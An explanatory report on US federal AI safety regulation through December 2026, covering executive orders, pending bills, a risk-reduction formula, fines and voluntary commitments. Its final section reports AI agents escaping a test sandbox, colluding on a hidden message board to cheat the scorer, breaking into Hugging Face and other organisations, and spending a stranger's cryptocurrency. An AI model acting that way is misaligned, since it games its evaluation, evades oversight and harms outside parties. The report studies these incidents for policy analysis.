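# Does federal regulation of AI safety reduce the risks it targets?

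## Federal AI rules as of December 2026 and the risks they name

Federal regulation of AI safety consists of the statutes, executive orders and agency rules that the United States government uses to try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Such regulation is limited, and Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Presidents have acted through executive orders, which a successor can cancel on taking office, and most of what the government now asks of AI developers is voluntary. Supporters and critics disagree about whether these rules reduce the dangers they target, partly because they treat different dangers and different rules as the same.

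### Kinds of risk and basic terms

An AI-specific risk is a danger that exists only because of AI systems. One example is a model that acts outside its developer's control. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face (public radio station WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A second example is a model that keeps running when a person tries to shut it down.

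An AI-aggravated risk is an older danger that AI makes cheaper to cause, more frequent or more severe. Criminals broke into computer networks long before chatbots could help them, and governments and terrorist groups sought biological weapons even earlier. The two kinds of risk can end in the same damage. A hospital whose network goes down suffers equally whether a criminal directed the model or the model broke in on its own. The remedies differ, because prosecutors may deter a criminal, but preventing a model from breaking in on its own depends on how its developer built, tested and confined it.

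Most proposals concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually define these by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This test is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops separating frontier models from the rest. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

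In June 2026, the Trump administration chose to define the models it is concerned about by their measured skill in cyber operations. Some of the duties the House is now considering would vary with the developer's revenue and resources.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Once copies circulate, neither the developer nor a federal agency can recall them, which limits any rule that relies on a company to monitor its model or switch it off.

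Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and its scope can vary. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* contrasts two drafts from 2026. A House draft would set aside state rules on AI development for three years, while a Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would displace state law only where it conflicts with federal law. Preemption matters here because several states passed laws on frontier models while Congress did not, so a federal statute might replace existing safety rules as well as add new ones.

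### Three executive orders and an accord

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can rely only on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and agencies began work on standards for testing and for critical infrastructure. Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, in an order that also cancelled other Biden measures, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

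Congress also considered barring state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The law firm Mintz, in *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026), took the vote as a sign of how contested preemption remained even among Republicans. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department was also to restrict certain broadband money for states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican,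 replied that an executive order cannot block states. He was right on the narrow legal point, since the order displaces no state law by itself and relies instead on lawsuits and funding limits. The order also gave developers no safety duties to replace the state duties it targeted.

In Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under much of the rest of the order, agencies were to harden federal networks, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain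 defensive tools. These measures are ways to lower a risk that AI aggravates without regulating AI.

The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift from "AI safety" (making models behave according to human values) to "AI security" (protecting against threats such as cyberattacks). It also pointed out that major developers may decline to take part and that the order came with no new money. The Treasury, which was to lead the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

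The government could still compel developers even though review was voluntary. In the same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued. The department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode makes it hard to divide rules simply into binding and voluntary, because a developer may not feel free to refuse a request from an administration with such powers.

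Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump told federal agencies the same day to adopt wherever the law allows. Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, sets out four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
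2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories accepted, on paper, responsibility for both kinds of risk, whereas Order 14409 deals almost entirely with cyber capability. But the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards at regular meetings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements; Trump called it "morally binding". In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according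 to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group can coordinate agencies, but it has no power over companies beyond what existing law gives the government.

### What binds today

In the first days of December 2026, no federal statute governed the safety of frontier models. The nearest thing to new legislation concerned chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed that the annual defense bill would include three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The defense bill had not yet passed.

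Other federal laws are binding but cover only part of the problem. Export controls limit who may buy advanced AI chips, and on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Criminal law also applies to people who misuse AI. In Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize the existing offenses of identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These offenses suit AI-aggravated risk much better than AI-specific risk, because they generally require that a person acted knowingly or with intent. If an AI agent breaks into a network on its own, there may be no such person to charge.

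Congress has also legislated on specific harms and on the Pentagon's purchases of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. The defense policy act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as poisoned training data and tampering, and to include it in contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC For AI?* (2026), expects those terms to influence security standards in the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much. However, the contractors' duties depend on rules that the Pentagon must first write.

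| Standing | Measure | Who has to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Export controls on AI chips | Chip sellers and exporters | Foreign rivals' access to advanced AI |
| Binding | Criminal law on fraud and computer intrusion | Anyone, with or without AI | AI-aggravated |
| Binding | TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images; platforms | AI-aggravated |
| Binding on the Pentagon, later on contractors | AI security framework in the 2026 defense act | Pentagon suppliers | Theft of and tampering with AI systems |
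| Voluntary | Review under Order 14409 | Developers that take part | Mostly AI-aggravated (cyber) |
| Voluntary | White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Both kinds |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act and other bills | Mostly frontier developers | Both kinds |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The binding measures deal with chips, criminals, images and government purchases, and none requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous behavior before releasing it.

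### The pending bills and the November elections

Lawmakers have proposed many ways to change this. The descriptions below draw on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and accounts by WLRN and Biometric Update.

- FRONTIER Act (Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat): incident reports, independent audits and emergency powers for the Secretary of Commerce.
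- AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican): developers would have to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.
- Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders, independent, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat): a ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
- Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal): compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release.
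- Stop Rogue AI Act (Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and Mike Lawler, Republican): federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents.
- AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat) and CLAIM Act (Trahan): a right to sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and two fellow Democrats proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act shortly before the midterm elections, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Order 14409 by calling for mandatory third-party testing, and the company has also drafted a bill.

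Progress has been slow despite sponsors from both parties. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a single 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that eleven of these bills had cleared the House Science Committee and none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety provisions, was in a different committee and had not had a hearing. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

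Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That figure combines concerns about safety, electricity bills and local building disputes, so it is weak evidence that voters want rules on frontier models in particular.

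The change has already affected the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. The incoming House also includes Scott Wiener, who as a California state senator wrote SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. He wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines.

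Stricter bills are now more likely to reach the floor, but it is much less certain that any will become law. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can still veto bills, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If every member voted, Democrats at their current count would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about who should lead on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on the subject, which would cut into their jurisdictions. A narrow bill on incident reporting or outside audits seems more likely to pass than a licensing system or a ban, though a serious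 accident could change that quickly.

Congress has never enacted a safety statute for frontier models, so nobody can measure how one affects the risks it targets. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some comes from state laws such as SB 53, in force only since January 2026, and some from what developers have done under voluntary commitments and federal testing. Chip export controls are binding federal rules with a longer record, but they have a different aim. Narrower federal rules on biology, hacking and faked images show how law performs against deliberate misuse. The remaining evidence comes from formal models of how developers respond to regulation and from safety rules in other dangerous industries, where researchers have had decades to count accidents.

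## How a rule lowers a risk, step by step and in numbers

A safety rule lowers a danger by changing what people or companies do. It fails if the danger comes from someone it does not cover, if the companies it covers ignore it, if the precaution it requires does little, or if the danger comes back by another route. A simple formula combines these four possibilities:

**share of risk removed = reach × compliance × effect × (1 − leakage)**

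The formula compares the result with a baseline, the risk that would exist without the rule. The baseline reflects the precautions developers take voluntarily. If every developer already tested its models for help with biological weapons, a law requiring such tests would remove almost none of the risk, even if everyone obeyed it.

### The four factors

Reach is the share of the risk that comes from actors the rule covers. If only a few companies can build a highly capable agent, a testing law for American frontier developers might cover most of the risk that such an agent escapes its developer's control. It would cover much less of the risk from AI-written fraud, because fraudsters can use older or open-weight models.

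Compliance is the share of covered conduct that follows the rule and, like every factor in the formula, it must be weighted by risk. Suppose a law tells ten developers to test their models before release and nine of them do. If the tenth is a careless company that accounts for half of the danger, compliance is 50 percent, rather than the 90 percent a simple count would give.

A rule's effect is the share of the risk it removes where developers follow it. If a law requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, its effect depends on whether the tests find those abilities and the safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt both. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and users keep finding prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The paper is still one of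 the main arguments for regulating frontier models, and its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Leakage is the share of the removed risk that returns by other routes. A criminal refused by one company's chatbot may turn to an open-weight model, and a developer may move to a country with lighter rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based, since few companies would give up a large market to avoid them. Leakage can exceed 100 percent, which means the rule raises risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explores this possibility in a formal model.

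The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI rule. The table starts from a risk of 100 units and assumes 70 percent compliance, a 50 percent effect and 30 percent leakage. The second column assumes a reach of 80 percent. The third assumes that capabilities spread to actors outside the rule until its reach falls to 40 percent.

| Step | Reach of 80 percent | Reach of 40 percent |
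|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Risk from covered actors | 80 | 40 |
| Part of it where actors follow the rule | 56 | 28 |
| Risk that disappears at first | 28 | 14 |
| Risk that returns by other routes | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Risk removed in the end | 19.6 | 9.8 |

With the wider reach, the rule removes about 20 percent of the risk (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7). None of the four factors looks especially bad, but multiplying them gives a small result. With the narrower reach, the rule removes about 10 percent, even though the companies it covers behave the same way in both cases. Diffusion may also raise the baseline risk because more people then have the dangerous capability, so the rule would remove a smaller share of a larger risk.

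The formula also shows roughly where improvements would matter most. In the first case, perfect compliance would raise the result from 20 to 28 percent, while a precaution that always worked would raise it to 39 percent with no change in enforcement. A legislature may therefore gain more by paying for better tests than by only increasing fines.

### The cases for and against regulation

The main economic argument for a rule is that developers do not bear most of the harm their models might do to other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which the developer would have borne only $5 million. The developer loses $5 million by taking the precaution, although society as a whole gains $90 million. Developers who decide on profit alone will therefore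 spend too little on safety.

Anderljung and colleagues briefly mention "negative externalities" as a reason for guardrails, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, explains them more fully. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Companies have the least reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

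Competition can make this worse. According to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a developer that commits to strict standards on its own may fall behind its rivals. A rule that binds all developers reduces that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described the result of this competition as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The same expert pointed out that every developer's employees are also at risk from other developers' recklessness. Developers may therefore want a common rule even if none would accept the same limits alone.

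A good reply to this argument is that companies can also lose customers by selling unsafe products. The 2025 edition acknowledges that damage to trust and reputation might give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition gives them to neglect it. This seems most plausible for failures that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes a client's files. It is less convincing for a biological attack in which nobody can establish which model helped the attacker. The report also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, so the case for underinvestment rests mostly on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

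*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models part of that theory. One company provides a general AI model, other companies adapt it, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the adapted versions. A moderate minimum helps if the adapting companies already invest something in safety, because they would otherwise invest too little. A very strict minimum might drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, or 100 percent compliance, so its results probably overstate the benefits of rules that companies can evade.

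One argument against regulation is that regulators may know too little to choose precautions that work. Developers usually know more about their models than any agency does. Anderljung and colleagues, who favor regulation, warn that an agency without enough experts may come to depend on the industry it supervises and enforce its rules weakly. Rules made too early may also lock in poor methods, or take time and money away from research on making models reliable.

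A rule's reach can shrink even when its text stays the same. A fixed compute threshold loses reach as algorithms improve, as Anderljung and colleagues recognized in 2023. Someone could also take an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it further.

Supporters have partial answers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time, based on how well new models perform on standard tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, would let governments replace computation as the measure if it stops being a useful guide. Either change could restore some of the rule's reach, but a lower threshold would also cover more developers, including smaller ones, which would make inspection harder. If millions of people could one day build such models, Anderljung and colleagues think governments might have to put more effort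 into regulating how the models are used and defending against dangerous uses.

They recommend disclosure requirements, audits and whistleblower protections to improve what regulators know. Starting with these measures is sensible because a regulator needs information before it can write a good safety standard. It also means the first rules may remove little risk themselves.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly arguing about different terms of the formula. The externality argument is a reason to think the baseline risk is too high, while the objections are reasons to think a particular rule would not lower it much.

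### Fines and compliance

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking it:

**fine × chance of being caught > gain from breaking the rule**

Suppose skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $50 million. To make that unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed $100 million if the regulator catches half of such violations, and $500 million if it catches 10 percent. Inspections and whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, so they can deter violations as much as larger fines do, and they also give the regulator information.

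California's SB 53 lets the state Attorney General seek a civil penalty in court of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic's annual run rate, a projection of a year's revenue from recent sales, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. That is about $9.2 million an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about six and a half minutes of revenue.

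Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). It stated in its stock-market filing that nobody had independently verified the result. Its revenue under standard accounting rules was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic would take in the amount of the fine in about eight minutes.

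OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million every ten or eleven minutes. The comparison between the two companies is only approximate, because they have calculated revenue differently in the past (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

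The fine is small relative to the business, but it may still deter violations. Revenue is not profit, and Ehsan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. More importantly, deterrence depends on what a company gains from the violation. SB 53 penalizes failures such as not publishing a required document, making false statements about compliance or not reporting an incident. If leaving out a document saves $50,000 of staff time, a $1 million fine is large enough even when the chance of being caught is only 10 percent, because the expected fine is $100,000.

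A company preparing to sell shares might gain far more by hiding a serious accident than it would lose to a $1 million fine, because the news could lower its share price. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The fine would add little to such a company's reasons for honesty, although investors could also sue over what it had concealed.

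Regulators can also raise compliance with penalties other than fines. Anderljung and colleagues discuss naming violators publicly, barring them from the market and revoking their licenses where licenses are required. Losing a week of sales would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion at its October run rate, so even a small chance of a ban could matter more than the largest fine under SB 53. But a regulator may hesitate to impose a ban for a minor offense, and companies will notice if it never imposes one.

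No fine can fully cover the harm from the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. This is a reason to penalize missing precautions before anyone is hurt. Violations are then harder to detect, however, because the regulator has to find them without an accident to draw attention to them.

### Why the result is hard to measure

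Catastrophes are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a rule works. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a rule cuts it by a fifth, to 0.8 percent. The rule raises the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from about 90 percent to about 92 percent.

More common harms, such as fraud, are easier to study. If there were thousands of cases a year and reliable records of which ones involved AI, researchers could detect a 20 percent fall. They would still have to show that the rule caused it.

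To measure how much a federal rule reduces harm, researchers would need a comparison group. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, but a federal rule would normally apply to all covered developers at once. Foreign developers make a poor comparison because they work under other laws and often with different chips and customers. Comparing the years before and after the rule is also unreliable because models become more capable in the meantime, so harm could rise even if the rule prevented some of it.

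Published safety documents, completed tests and incident reports are easier to count than prevented attacks. These counts are useful measures of compliance, but several other things must happen before a document prevents an attack. Incident reports may also increase because a new law requires companies to report what they previously kept private. That kind of increase doesn't show that the danger has grown or that the law has failed.

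For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, recommend drawing on many kinds of evidence. The science of evaluating AI models is immature, so they would also use historical cases, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They note that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. One accident under a rule, or one year without any, is therefore not enough to show whether the rule works.

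Such evidence can at least help estimate individual factors, such as effect (from tests of safeguards) and compliance (from inspections). Leakage is harder to measure, because a regulator would have to follow people who have moved to models it does not supervise.

The uncertainties also multiply. Suppose reach is between 60 and 90 percent, compliance between 50 and 90 percent, effect between 20 and 70 percent, and leakage between 10 and 50 percent. The rule could remove from 3 to 51 percent of the risk. These ranges are invented, but real estimates for a new AI rule are unlikely to be narrower.

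### Break-even analysis

When nobody can estimate a rule's benefit directly, an analyst can calculate how large the benefit must be to cover the rule's cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Dividing $1 billion by $1 trillion gives 0.001, so the rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

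The four-factor formula helps us judge whether a cut of that size is plausible. If the baseline probability is 1 percent a year, the rule in the first column of the table lowers it by 0.196 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.96 billion a year, nearly twice the cost. With half the reach, the benefit falls to $0.98 billion, slightly less than the cost.

The method lets people disagree about a specific number. A critic who thinks the rule is too expensive has to argue that it would cut the probability by less than one in a thousand, and a supporter has to explain how it would cut it by more.

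Its main weakness is that nobody can measure the change in probability. The result also depends heavily on the baseline risk, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree on how probable the severe risks are. If the true baseline were 0.1 percent a year, the same rule would bring only $196 million in benefits, and even a rule that removed the entire risk would only break even.

The assumed loss matters just as much. Raising it from $1 trillion to $10 trillion lowers the cut in risk needed to justify the rule to 0.01 percentage points, and a large enough assumed loss makes almost any rule seem worthwhile. The rule's cost is also uncertain because it includes the value of useful products that are delayed or never released. An analyst who wants to approve or reject a rule can usually find defensible assumptions to support that decision.

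## What developers do without a federal rule

The effect of a federal rule should be measured against what developers do without one, and the record since 2023 gives some evidence of that. AI companies have signed commitments, published safety policies, paused training and shelved a planned release without a federal law requiring them to. Over the same years, their agents broke into other organizations' computer systems, and the companies often didn't notice for weeks or months.

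### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments.

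Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that its own publications up to December 31, 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

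The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3 percent.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92.2 percent, but half of them make no such models and received the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators, so the five that scored anything could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent. Weak protection matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

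These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well but have good reason to keep the details secret. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. They also could not tell which precautions companies would have taken without the promise. For example, all 16 published what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it advertises the models.

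The average probably understates compliance among the companies that matter most for frontier risk. The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. Turning the commitments into law would therefore change less at those six companies than the overall average suggests. The largest gains would come from securing model weights, where even the best companies met only two of three indicators, and from developers that never signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which is now a leading developer.

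Companies can also change their safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

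Both changes fit the economic argument that a developer that takes precautions alone may fall behind its rivals. They also mean that voluntary precautions may weaken when competition is closest, which is when developers are probably most tempted to skip a test.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known incident began during a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not plan to release could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

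Agents running on the two models escaped from that environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to do well on the test, often by cheating. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates in OpenAI's own technical report show that the company had several chances to intervene earlier.

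| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on an internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 27 | Moved through the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests |
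| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Broke into OpenAI's own systems | Detected the activity, informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI identified its own agents as the source a week after the intrusion ended.

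OpenAI then let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most often, they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

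The investigation was useful but narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in their full report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its planned repairs. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' behavior but depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about the company's own failures. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would need deep access and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

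OpenAI's wider review uncovered more cases. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents and was analyzing about 50 petabytes of data. The company still considered the Hugging Face breach the worst incident it had found.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorized access to Australia's national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI also confirmed unauthorized access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents linked to OpenAI had made unauthorized test edits that readers never saw. Its technology chief said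 that millions of automated requests may also have contributed to an outage in May, though nobody has proved this. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) gives the foundation's account.

OpenAI now publishes a list of incidents. When Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* described the list, it had 19 entries, mostly from May and June. The company published four June incidents together, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one of the four, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, which may be the Australian case, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site blocked its first request.

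Other developers besides OpenAI have had models get out. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests. The breaches dated back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also acknowledged that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

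No one told the agents to break in, but OpenAI found signs that its training had encouraged the behavior by rewarding agents that completed tasks in unintended ways. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A federal power limited to blocking public releases would not have covered the research prototype either, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

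### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

OpenAI responded with restrictions that no federal rule required. It first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let work resume case by case. On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

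OpenAI also widened its automated monitoring of agents. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This voluntary monitoring requires substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 percent to the amount needed to run the monitored models.

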